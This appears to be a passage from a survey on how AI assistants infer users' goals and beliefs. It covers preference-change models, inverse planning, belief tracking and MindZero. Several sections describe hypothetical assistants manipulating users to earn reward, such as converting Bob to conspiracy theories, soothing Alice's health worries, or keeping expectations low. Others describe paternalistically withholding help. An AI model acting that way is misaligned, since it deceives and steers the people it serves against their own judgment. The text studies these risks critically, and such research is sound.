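Inferring goals from behavior avoids the wording problem, but behavior also reflects impulse and error. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who decides rationally whether to open a recommended item $s$ but stays on it for a time determined by impulse. A person of type $\theta$ gets reward $r_\theta(s)$ from opening the item and stays for an expected time of $1/\alpha_\theta(s)$. Since the two quantities are separate, an hour-long visit can be worth less to the person than a one-minute visit. An assistant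 that measures value by time spent will therefore mistake the person's impulses for their goals.

Errors of skill cause the same confusion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that an algorithm which assumes people act rationally and with full information may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

Reflection would in principle correct for haste, impulse and false belief. But nobody can observe what a user would want after perfect reflection, so the assistant has to guess, and if it is confident in its guess, it can override what the user said. Asking for approval afterward is an imperfect substitute. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people come to value an option more once they have chosen it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant may therefore win an undecided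 user's approval whichever of two options it steers them toward.

### The Fantasia argument

Looking for the user's goal assumes that there is one to find. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem*, argue that often there isn't one yet. Their title refers to the 1940 film in which Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep. The broom keeps carrying water until the room floods. Their argument has four premises:

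1. People often ask for help before they have formed their goals.
2. Current assistants treat the request as a complete statement of intent and carry it out.
3. Carrying it out at that stage can cut the user's thinking short or misdirect it.
4. Existing methods don't fix this, because they assume that the user has a goal and merely failed to state it.

They conclude that assistants should help people form and refine their goals over time.

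Jo and colleagues cite studies for the first premise in which people write a quick prompt, see what goes wrong and revise. They give three causes for this behavior. People prefer immediate results to planning. They also can't easily imagine the kinds of help available, so someone asks for a draft of a personal statement without realizing that the assistant could help them work out what to write about. And people can't describe much of what they want in advance, though they recognize it when they see it.

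The second premise concerns training and design. Developers commonly train models to give good answers to requests as written, which rewards polished, confident output even when the request is vague. A single text box encourages one-shot requests. With a subscription, each further prompt feels free, so users have little reason to stop and think.

The third premise covers three kinds of harm. In premature execution, the user gets a finished product too early and spends more effort repairing it than planning would have taken. In false satisfaction, the answer feels helpful but doesn't address the real problem, as when a burnt-out person asks for productivity tips and the assistant provides them. In anchoring, the first draft sets the structure and tone of everything that follows.

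As for the fourth premise, clarifying questions work only if the user knows the answer, and personalization assumes a stable profile. Jo and colleagues tried two methods that train models to ask questions, and both still missed needs of this kind. Their test illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it, because they chose the scenarios themselves and judged the results qualitatively.

The weakest point is the word "often" in the first premise, because a vague prompt doesn't prove that the user's goal is vague. Someone who types "fix this" may know exactly what they want and expect the assistant to work it out from the code. The argument is strongest for essays, designs and personal advice, and weakest for tasks like the package error, where the user can see at once whether the program runs.

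Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, turn the idea into a training method. Let $I_t$ be the set of requirements the user has formed by turn $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(I_t)$ the more specific requirements that the user would recognize if they came up. A reply $r_t$ adds the ones it engages, either by asking about them directly or by showing an example that satisfies them:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{I' \in \mathcal{R}(I_t) : r_t \text{ engages } I'\}$$

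Someone who wants a poem about "an animal" may see a draft about a dog and realize that they want the poem to be about a pet. They can't yet answer "What type of pet?" because they haven't formed that preference, but seeing a draft about a cat might help them form it. In training, the model earns a point for each requirement that a simulated user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

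On simulated creative-writing tasks, the best trained version of one model scored 45.2% on discovery, while the same model instructed to help users discover what they want scored 39.0%. Another model given those instructions mainly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its score on a drawing task fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. This drop partly reflects the design, because the researchers built the simulated users to be unable to answer such questions.

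In a study with 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the one with instructions. With about 25 people in each group, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person. The method looks promising, but the evidence from real users is weak.

### Productive friction and its costs

Jo and colleagues propose "productive friction", meaning brief pauses that help users work out what help they need. At each turn, the assistant would choose among four actions on the basis of the conversation so far. In the package case, it could:

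- offer a kind of help the programmer hadn't considered, such as setting up one environment for the whole project;
- ask for missing information, such as which environment the programmer meant to use;
- help the programmer form the goal, for instance by asking whether the program is for one afternoon or for a team to maintain;
- go ahead and fix the error.

They also suggest matching support to the stages of a particular kind of work. When someone is writing a story, the assistant would estimate whether the writer is still collecting ideas, arranging them or polishing sentences, and help with that stage.

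One objection is delay. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people who used the model with added instructions complained that it "wasted time" before starting. An agent that wrongly assumes a decided user is undecided slows that user down on every request.

Delaying a draft can also be counterproductive, because people often discover what they want by looking at one. Jo and colleagues make this point themselves, though it is in tension with their warning against premature execution. The training results suggest a compromise, since the best version of the model alternated between exploring alternatives and developing one of them. A version that kept offering options and questions scored only 34.9% on discovery. A quick draft seems to do less harm if it is rough, comes with alternatives and is easy for the user to discard.

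Paternalism is a harder objection to answer. When a student asks for solutions to a problem set, Jo and colleagues assume that the student really needs to understand the concepts. But a student who knows the material and has another deadline would type the same request. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a programmer may reasonably prefer "vibe coding", which means accepting code that works without caring why, but warn that this can backfire when bugs appear later. An assistant can mention that risk once and still write the code. Withholding the code until the programmer has reflected would replace the programmer's judgment about the goal with the assistant's.

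The assistant's own suggestions can anchor people too. Some users of the trained model found its options "overwhelming" and "a bit standardised". An assistant that offers an undecided person three options strongly influences what they end up wanting. Kim and colleagues leave this out of their model by assuming that the assistant can only bring out leanings the user already has. They acknowledge that some people may form their goals entirely through the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over those goals.

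### When help changes the goal

Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget all that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use this example to ask whether the assistant should serve her earlier or later wishes. They add that an assistant that learns to maximize Alice's future satisfaction may soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging good habits, because soothing her works better. She would end up truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

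To analyze such cases, they define a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle, \qquad \mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

$\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are states and actions, as in a POMDP. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. Under the transition rule $\mathcal{T}$, an action can change both the world and how the user judges it. Two versions of the same person may then disagree about which policy is best, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

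In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now rates this at −100. If the assistant does it anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates each further showing at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, then showing him theories at all $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2).$$

Converting him yields more total reward for any plan longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the user's average reward after the change can exceed the best available without it, influencing the user always yields more total reward when the plan is long enough.

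They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The user's at each moment | Converting Bob pays off |
| **Final reward** | The user's at the end, applied to everything | Converting Bob pays off even in one step |
| **Initial reward** | The user's at the start | It can lock in early views, or push people into lives they come to hate |
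| **Natural shifts** | The user's as it would have developed without the assistant | It gives no credit for improving on that development, and can still reward bad influence |
| **Constrained real-time** | The user's at each moment, if the assistant leaves its development unchanged | In most of the examples only inaction qualifies |
| **Myopic reward** | The user's for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant can't plan |
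| **Privileged reward** | That of one version of the user picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and pursuing that version's wishes can still change the user |
| **ParetoUD** | That of every version the user could become | One objection is enough to block an action |

Under initial reward, an assistant gains nothing by changing the user's judgments, because it ignores the later ones. For the same reason, it can keep steering the user toward something he has come to hate. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. By his initial judgment, the assistant should push him into poetry. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still uses his initial judgment.

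Shortening the assistant's planning horizon doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out slow influence, but the assistant can still benefit from clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later. With a longer horizon, the assistant takes that loss into account but also has time to manipulate the user over many steps.

ParetoUD is their own proposal. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy $\pi$ to do at least as well as inaction by every reachable version of the user's judgment:

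$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the assistant chooses one that it cannot improve on for one version of the user without doing worse for another. This permits influence that all versions welcome. But doing nothing always passes, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does.

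The package error should be an easy case for ParetoUD, but only if the assistant keeps beliefs separate from wants. Both before and after the correction, the programmer wants the program to run. However, Carroll and colleagues define $\theta$ to cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs. A programmer who thinks the package is missing may rate "switch environments" as a waste of time. If the assistant records that rating as a preference, the mistaken programmer can veto the correction. Carroll and colleagues suggest treating beliefs as part of the state and evaluating outcomes as the user would with correct beliefs, but they admit that this separation is hard to make in practice.

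### Coadaptive and constructive alignment

Two proposals from 2026 accept that assistants will change people and try to manage the change. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, use a POMDP whose hidden state includes the user's trust, expectations and comfort. The assistant gets one reward for the task and another for the user's satisfaction:

$$\mathbf{R}(e, p, a) = \langle r_{\text{task}}(e, a),\; r_{\text{sat}}(e, p, a) \rangle$$

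Here $e$ is the state of the task, $p$ is the user's internal state and $a$ is the assistant's action. A robot that detects a drop in the user's trust might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some speed to regain that trust.

In a preliminary study, students were told to steer a robot either competently or incompetently while others watched without knowing the instruction. The watchers' ratings of competence correlated with the instruction at 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements can predictably change what people think of it, but not that anyone benefits from the change.

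The satisfaction reward also reintroduces the problem of Bob, because $r_{\text{sat}}$ depends on a state of mind that the assistant can alter. Tsoi and colleagues say an agent might pleasantly surprise a person by exceeding their low expectations. An agent that earns reward this way has a reason to keep expectations low. They call the general danger "influential inseparability", meaning that whatever lets an agent improve someone's state of mind also lets it manipulate that person. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may change a person's trust, but leave the design of such safeguards to future work.

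Kanwal and Tran put the safeguards at the center. In their view, preferences come in layers (momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values), change over time and take shape partly through interaction. They track beliefs separately from preferences, which avoids the veto problem in the package case. The assistant tries to improve the user's well-being within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** It limits conflict between the layers, such as longer hours at a job that the person took to support a family they now rarely see.
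- **Reflective endorsement.** The person, judging from their final preferences, shouldn't regret what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** Preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under a comparison policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences shouldn't grow, on average.
- **Empowerment.** The less certain the assistant is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

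They regard ParetoUD as too cautious, and their constraints do handle some cases more flexibly. Reflective endorsement protects Derek, who would regret becoming a poet. Bob ends up glad of his new beliefs, so reflective endorsement doesn't protect him, but epistemic integrity does if the theories are false. If the assistant instead changed Bob's tastes without telling him anything false, only bounded influence would be likely to stop it.

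That constraint needs work. It compares expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under the comparison policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B, \qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures distance, $B$ is a total budget and $\delta_{\max}$ is meant to limit the speed of change. As written, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the distance itself, so it allows a sudden jump up to that limit but rules out a slow drift beyond it. The choice of comparison policy, $\pi_0$, matters just as much. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the comparison in education, since a tutor is supposed to change students. For addiction, comparing with no intervention would protect the preferences that harm the person. They leave designers to choose the comparison policy, the distance and the limits,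 and they report no experiments.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how preferences change across whole populations, where the effect of alignment also depends on how people are connected and how much they differ.

Few assistants need to meet all of these requirements. Kanwal and Tran argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, and that simpler models may suffice where influence is small and brief. An assistant that explains one package error can take the programmer's goal as given. But one that works with the same programmer every day for years will also affect which projects the programmer thinks are worth starting, so it will need the stricter limits.

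## Inferring beliefs from what a person does

Whichever target an assistant chooses, it has to estimate what the user believes now. In the package case, the assistant could infer the user's belief from the request they typed. But a person looking for something in a kitchen usually types nothing, so a robot helping them can only infer their beliefs from where they walk, what they open, and what they look at but don't take.

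### Inverse planning

Planning works out what to do from a goal and a belief. Inverse planning runs this calculation backward, from what someone did to the goals and beliefs that would have made it sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed this in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people understand one another, and designers of assistants have since borrowed it.

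That first version inferred only goals, and assumed that people know where everything is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extended it to infer goals and beliefs together. The fullest version comes from Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. It works like this:

1. List the possible pairs of a goal and a belief, and give each pair a prior probability.
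2. For each pair, work out what the person can see from where they stand, and update the belief to match. Someone who thinks the apple is in the cupboard stops thinking so when they open the cupboard and it isn't there.
3. For each pair, make a plan. Score every available action by $Q$, the reward that a person with this goal and belief would expect after taking it, minus a small cost for each step.
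4. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that better actions are more likely but mistakes remain possible.
5. Update the probability of each pair by Bayes' rule, using the probability that the pair gives to the action the person actually took.
6. Repeat with the next action.

The conversion in step 4 is called a softmax:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(b, g, a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(b, g, a')}}$$

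Here $a$ is the action, $b$ the belief and $g$ the goal. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best one. Suppose that the person can go left or right and each step has a reward of $-1$. A step the wrong way lowers their total reward by 2, since they have to take it back. With $\beta = 1.1$, they set off the right way with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.2})$, or 0.90. With $\beta = 0.2$, the probability is 0.60.

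For a single action, the 2017 version combines all of this in one line:

$$P(b_0, b_1, g, v, s \mid a) \;\propto\; \underbrace{P(a \mid b_1, g)}_{\text{planning}}\; \underbrace{P(b_1 \mid v, b_0)}_{\text{belief update}}\; \underbrace{P(v \mid s)}_{\text{perception}}\; \underbrace{P(b_0, g, s)}_{\text{prior}}$$

The person starts with belief $b_0$, gets a view $v$ of the scene $s$, and ends up with belief $b_1$. The scene is on the left-hand side because the observer may not know it either, and can learn about it from how the person behaves.

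### The apple and the biscuits

Someone walks into a kitchen where the apple is in the fridge and the biscuits are in the cupboard. A robot considers three explanations of what this person wants and believes. It sees them walk to the cupboard, open it, leave the biscuits and keep searching.

| | Prior | Likelihood of walking to the cupboard | Posterior | Likelihood of passing over the biscuits and searching on | Posterior |
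|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants the apple, wrongly thinks it is in the cupboard** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| **Wants the apple, knows it is in the fridge** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Wants the biscuits in the cupboard** | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

For the walk, the robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.27, 0.03 and 0.36. It then divides each result by their total, 0.66, to get the first set of posteriors (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The walk nearly rules out a person who knows where the apple is, but doesn't distinguish the mistaken apple-seeker from the biscuit-seeker. Both would walk the same way, so the odds between them stay at three to four.

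Passing over the biscuits does separate them. The products are now 0.216, 0.003 and 0.018, and dividing the first by their sum, 0.237, gives a probability of 0.91 that the person wants the apple and is wrong about where it is. The robot can now say something useful, such as "The apple is in the fridge."

A robot that inferred only goals would get this wrong because it would assume that the person knows where everything is. It would start with probabilities of 0.6 for the apple and 0.4 for the biscuits, and use only the likelihoods for a well-informed apple-seeker. After both actions it would still give the biscuits a probability of 0.75, so it would offer biscuits to someone who had just ignored them.

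The result also depends on how purposeful the person is, because each move reveals less when the person wanders a lot. With $\beta = 0.2$, the likelihoods for the walk become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, and the posteriors become 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44.

Sometimes quite different pairs of beliefs and goals explain the same action about equally well. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues describe Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book so badly that he went anyway. If he is carrying a book due tomorrow, he probably knew the library was closed and came to use the night drop box. An assistant will often need extra evidence like the book to tell such explanations apart, because proofs show that behavior alone can't, in general, determine both beliefs and goals.

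### How closely the method matches human judgment

To test the 2017 version, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and mistakenly expected to find that truck behind the building, even though the Mexican truck isn't in the scene.

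The participants rated what the student wanted and what he had believed at the start, in 73 variants of the scene. The researchers compared these ratings with the output of the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
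| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only, with no model of the mind | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out beliefs also made the model worse at inferring desires, as in the biscuit example. Leaving out the effort of walking had a similar effect, because a detour is evidence about what a person thinks or wants only if they would rather avoid detours.

The last row weakens the case for the theory, because a simple rule that infers beliefs from the direction of movement did as well on beliefs as the full model. But the researchers had to fit ten weights to these particular ratings to make the rule work, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each. The rule did much worse in another experiment, in which people couldn't see the food carts and had to work out where they were from the path of someone who could. There the full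 model reached 0.91 and the movement rule 0.61, even with 48 fitted weights. That experiment also suggests that robots with a poor view of a room could learn where things are by watching a person who sees better.

Beliefs were harder to predict than desires in both the 2011 and the 2017 work. In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that this is because actions show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, it is easier to tell from a woman's reach for a glass that she wants it than to tell what she thinks is in it.

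People sometimes change their minds, which makes their goals harder to infer. In the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues had 16 people watch a dot move through a maze and judge which of three marked places it was heading for. A model that held the goal fixed correlated with their judgments at 0.82, and one that let the goal change along the way reached 0.97. When people judged afterward what the dot had been aiming for earlier in its path, the correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the changing-goal model. In the kitchen, someone who passes over the biscuits may have wanted them until they saw what kind they were, but a robot limited to the three explanations in the table can't consider that possibility.

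These correlations all show that the model's inferences resemble those of human observers. They don't show whether the inferences are accurate, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no actual beliefs. The model could still be wrong about a real person in a kitchen even if it agreed with observers, since observers can easily share a mistake.

### Beliefs from what a person could have seen

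An assistant can also infer beliefs from what causes them. A person's belief about where an object is depends mainly on what they have seen, so an assistant that keeps track of what they have seen can estimate the belief before they act on it.

Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot system that relies on this alone. The robot keeps one map of where it last saw each object and a second map of where it estimates the person believes each object to be. Both begin as copies of a map made in advance. Whenever the robot sees the person, it works out which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to read from across a room. It then updates the person's map only for objects that are in front of them with no wall in between. If the robot loses sight of the person, it fills in a plausible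 route between the last sighting and the next, and updates the person's map along that route too.

The test took place in a simulated house, in a scenario named "Parents are Out!" A simulated person leaves a tidy home, and the children throw a party that displaces almost everything. The person then returns and walks through the rooms with the robot following. The robot's estimates of where the person thought objects were were off by about 0.36 meters on average. Part of this error comes from the simulator, which doesn't report exactly where the cameras point. Even in a house where nothing had moved, the error was nearly 0.25 meters.

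The robot can then compare the two maps and mention objects that the person is wrong about. To avoid alerts about every misplaced object in the house, a language model picks out the ones that matter for the person's activity, such as making a sandwich. When the model considered objects one at a time and reasoned about each, 77% of the objects it picked were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant ones. When it got the whole list at once, it found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. Kolb and colleagues prefer the first method because they expect people to mind a useless alert more than a missing one. That seems right for making a sandwich, but if someone has left a pan on a hot stove, a missing alert is probably worse.

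The simulated person had perfect perception, so anything in view registered at once and stayed in memory. Real people can look straight at their keys and fail to see them. The researchers suggest replacing "seen" or "not seen" with a probability that the person saw an object, based on the angle and how long the object was in view. They also ran the system on a wheeled robot but give no accuracy figures for it.

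The two kinds of evidence work well together because tracking what someone has seen can supply the priors for inverse planning. If the kitchen robot knows that the person hasn't been in the room since somebody moved the apple to the fridge, it might start with a probability of 0.55 that the person wants the apple but doesn't know it has moved, 0.05 that they want the apple and know where it is, and 0.4 that they want the biscuits. The walk to the cupboard then raises the probability of the false belief to 0.58, compared with 0.41 under the earlier priors, so it is the leading explanation before the person has opened anything.

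### A user who forgets

Both methods assume that a belief lasts until new evidence changes it, but people also forget. Zhu and colleagues built forgetting into the user model for the maze task described earlier, in which the user looks at an object, remembers it and walks to the matching exit.

Since $\theta$ is the chance of forgetting at each step, a user still remembers seeing the object after $n$ steps with probability $(1-\theta)^n$, which is about 8% for five steps at $\theta = 0.4$. The simulated users learned sensible ways to cope. With a perfect memory, they looked once and went straight to the exit. At 0.4, they looked several times before leaving. At 0.7, they left, forgot, and went back to check. At 1.0, they turned at random without looking. An observer who didn't know about the memory loss would see only dawdling and backtracking.

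A user's belief depends on what they remember now. With a tilde for remembered versions of observations and actions, it is

$$\tilde b_t(s_t) \;\propto \sum_{s_0, \dots, s_{t-1}} P(s_0)\, \mathcal{O}(\tilde o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{i=1}^{t} \mathcal{O}(\tilde o_i \mid s_i)\, \mathcal{T}(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, \tilde a_{i-1}).$$

The formula scores every history the world might have had by how well it fits the user's present memories, then adds up the scores of the histories that end in the same state. The ordinary POMDP update takes much less computation because it only revises the previous belief, but it would give the wrong answer here. Under that update, a user who saw a ball would still believe in the ball after forgetting the sighting, because the previous belief already reflects it. When the user recomputes the belief from memory, forgetting the sighting returns the belief to even odds between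 the two objects.

From the user's moves, the assistant has to infer both $\theta$, which stays fixed, and the user's memory, which keeps changing. An exact answer would require it to consider every way the memories might have decayed, and that number explodes as the steps go by. The researchers use a nested particle filter instead. A particle is one specific guess with a weight attached. The outer particles are guesses about $\theta$, and each one carries its own set of inner particles, which are guesses about what a user with that $\theta$ remembers. Each time the user moves, the filter does the following:

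1. It goes through the outer guesses $\theta^i$ one by one and, inside each, through the remembered histories $\tilde h^{(i,j)}$.
2. It ages each remembered history by a step, adding the latest observation and blanking sightings of the object at random with probability $\theta^i$.
3. It computes the belief that this history supports, using the formula above.
4. It looks up $L^{(i,j)}$, the probability that a user with that belief and that $\theta^i$ would make the move that the assistant just saw.
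5. It multiplies the weight of each inner guess by $L^{(i,j)}$.
6. It multiplies the weight of each outer guess by the sum of its new inner weights, then rescales the outer weights so that they add up to 1.
7. It rescales the inner weights inside each outer guess in the same way.
8. It returns all the guesses with their new weights, ready for the next move.

For example, suppose the filter has two guesses, $\theta = 0.2$ and $\theta = 0.8$, each with weight 0.5 and five inner memories. The user has seen a ball. After one step of decay, the ball is still in four of the five memories under 0.2, but in only one of the five under 0.8. The user then turns back toward the room where the ball is. Suppose someone who remembers the ball does this with probability 0.05, and someone who has forgotten it does so with probability 0.8. The move then has an average probability of 0.20 under $\theta = 0.2$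 and 0.65 under $\theta = 0.8$. The weight on 0.8 rises from 0.5 to 0.76, and the probability that the user has forgotten the ball rises from 0.5 to 0.94. The move is therefore stronger evidence about what the user remembers now than about how forgetful they are in general.

In simulation, the filter found the right $\theta$ quickly. Zhu and colleagues ran it on users with 11 different values of $\theta$, for 100 steps each. The average error in $\theta$ was 90% lower at step 45 than after the first step, and 95% lower at step 78. It ended below 0.01. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter's estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with those values behave alike. The filter also converged more slowly when the simulated users acted more randomly.

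These conditions were favorable because the researchers used the same model to generate the users' behavior and to interpret it. Each true value of $\theta$ was also one of the 11 for which they had already trained a policy. A real person's memory doesn't fade at one constant rate, and the researchers acknowledge that their model is probably too simple for realistic users.

The assistant described earlier, which chose between silence, reminders and suggested moves, relied on this filter. It also learned to time its help sensibly. It reminded moderately forgetful users near the end of each attempt, just before they chose between exits. For a user with no memory, it waited until the last step and then suggested a move. The assistant learned only when to give each kind of help. Fixed rules supplied the content, taking the best move from the known maze and the reminder from a saved list of important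 sightings. The tests had no human users, so it is not yet known whether the filter can infer a real person's forgetfulness from their movements.

### MindZero: practicing the inference in advance

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because every hypothesis needs its own plan. In the 2011 version of the food-truck task, the program tried seven levels of desire for each of three trucks, which makes 343 combinations, and solved a separate POMDP for each one. A kitchen with dozens of objects would have far more combinations, and the robot would have to keep up with a person who is already moving.

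MindZero, which its developers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does most of this work during training. A language model looks at what someone has done so far and proposes $N$ hypotheses $m^{(i)}$ about their mental state, each with a probability $q^{(i)}$. Nobody tells it what the person was really thinking. It earns a reward for hypotheses that explain the person's actions well:

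$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log\!\left[P(a_{1:t} \mid m^{(i)}, s_{1:t})\, P(m^{(i)})\right] - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q^{(i)} \log q^{(i)}$$

In the first sum, $P(a_{1:t} \mid m^{(i)}, s_{1:t})$ is the probability of everything the person has done, given the hypothesis and the situations they were in. $P(m^{(i)})$ is how plausible the hypothesis was to begin with. The second part, entropy, rewards the model for spreading its probabilities out. Zhang and colleagues compare the observed actions to an answer key in their summary for general readers.

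The apple example shows why the formula needs both parts. After the walk to the cupboard, prior times likelihood came to 0.27, 0.03 and 0.36. If the model puts all its probability on the biscuits, it scores $\log 0.36$, or −1.02. If it reports the correct posterior (0.41, 0.05 and 0.55), it scores $\log 0.66$, or −0.42, and no other split of the probability scores higher. So for a given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when the model reports the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy part, the correct posterior would score −1.25, and the model would score higher (−1.02) by putting all its probability on the biscuits.

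The method still needs a way to estimate how likely the actions are. The researchers used a planning program for a simple grid world and a large language model for simulated homes. The language model also judged whether a goal was plausible. This check guards against goals that include every object in the house, which would make almost any action look likely.

Zhang and colleagues compared MindZero with untrained models and with two methods that reason when the question comes up. AutoToM builds a model of the person and works backward through it, much like inverse planning, and ThoughtTracing keeps several hypotheses and reweights them as evidence arrives. In one test, the systems answered two-choice questions about the beliefs and goals of someone searching a home. In another, a helper watched someone doing household tasks in a simulator and joined in. Speed-up is the time the person takes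 alone divided by the time with help, minus 1. Computation is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| | Questions right | Cost | Speed-up | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B, a small open model** | 42.8% | 10.9 | 2.3% | 213.1 |
| **Qwen3-4B with MindZero training** | 72.7% | 13.1 | 19.1% | 201.2 |
| **Qwen3-4B in ThoughtTracing** | 54.5% | 291.2 | not run | |
| **Qwen3-4B in AutoToM** | 54.7% | 177.5 | not run | |
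| **Qwen3-235B, a much larger model** | 54.5% | 80.4 | 12.3% | 1,101.6 |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 67.2% | undisclosed | 17.7% | undisclosed |
| **Gemini-3-Flash in AutoToM** | 80.2% | undisclosed | not run | |

Before training, the small model did worse than guessing on the questions. Afterward, it outscored a model from the same family with nearly sixty times as many parameters, with almost no extra computation. Another small model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 77.8% after the same training. AutoToM running on Gemini-3-Flash still scored highest. The researchers left AutoToM and ThoughtTracing out of the helping tests because both were too slow to keep up with a moving person.

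A 19.1% speed-up means that the person finished in about 16% less time. Each part of the method contributed. The speed-up fell to 17.0% without the plausibility check, 10.3% with a single hypothesis, and 5.2% without the entropy part. The last result is about what one would expect from a helper that decides too early.

MindZero looked even better in the grid world, with speed-ups of up to 24.5%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced none. Those two models kept changing their guess about the person's goal, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. But the comparison was uneven, because only MindZero's instructions included the hint that the person always goes for the nearest object first.

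The researchers also tested the household version with 12 students, who controlled a character in a simulated apartment through four tasks. Compared with a person working alone, they finished 19.7% faster with MindZero's help, 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash, and 2.6% faster with the untrained small model. The untrained model slowed people down on two of the tasks. The difference between MindZero and Gemini-3-Flash was not statistically significant ($p = 0.24$), but a study with 12 people could easily miss a real difference.

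These speed-ups are little evidence of how well the model infers beliefs, because in the helping tests it guessed only at goals. The helper then moved objects itself, the kind of help described earlier as task completion. The household questions are the only part of the evaluation that covers beliefs.

### Accuracy, cost and what each method must be told

| | Accuracy, as tested | Computing cost | What someone must supply |
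|---|---|---|---|
| **Inverse planning** (Baker and colleagues, 2017) | Correlations of 0.91 (desires) and 0.78 (beliefs) with human observers | A new plan for every belief and goal considered | The possible goals and beliefs, the layout, the cost of each action |
| **Tracking what a person has seen** (Kolb and colleagues) | About 0.36 meters from a simulated person's beliefs | Vision models running all the time, then simple matching | A starting map, notice of any object added or removed, a rule for what people notice |
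| **Nested particle filter** (Zhu and colleagues) | Error in $\theta$ down 90% by step 45, with simulated users | Light in use, but a policy trained in advance for every $\theta$ | The rules of the task, the user's goal, the way memory decays |
| **MindZero** (Zhang and colleagues) | 72.7% to 77.8% on household questions; 19.7% speed-up with 12 people | One pass through a small model, after training on several high-end chips | Records of behavior, and a planner or large model to judge them |

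The accuracy figures measure different things, so they can't show which method is best. None of these tests compared an inferred belief with what a real person said they believed at the time. Kolb and colleagues point out that nobody has collected such data for an ordinary home or workplace. Collecting it would be tedious, because someone would have to keep stopping people to ask, for example, where they think the scissors are. Without it, we can't tell how often these systems infer real users' beliefs correctly.

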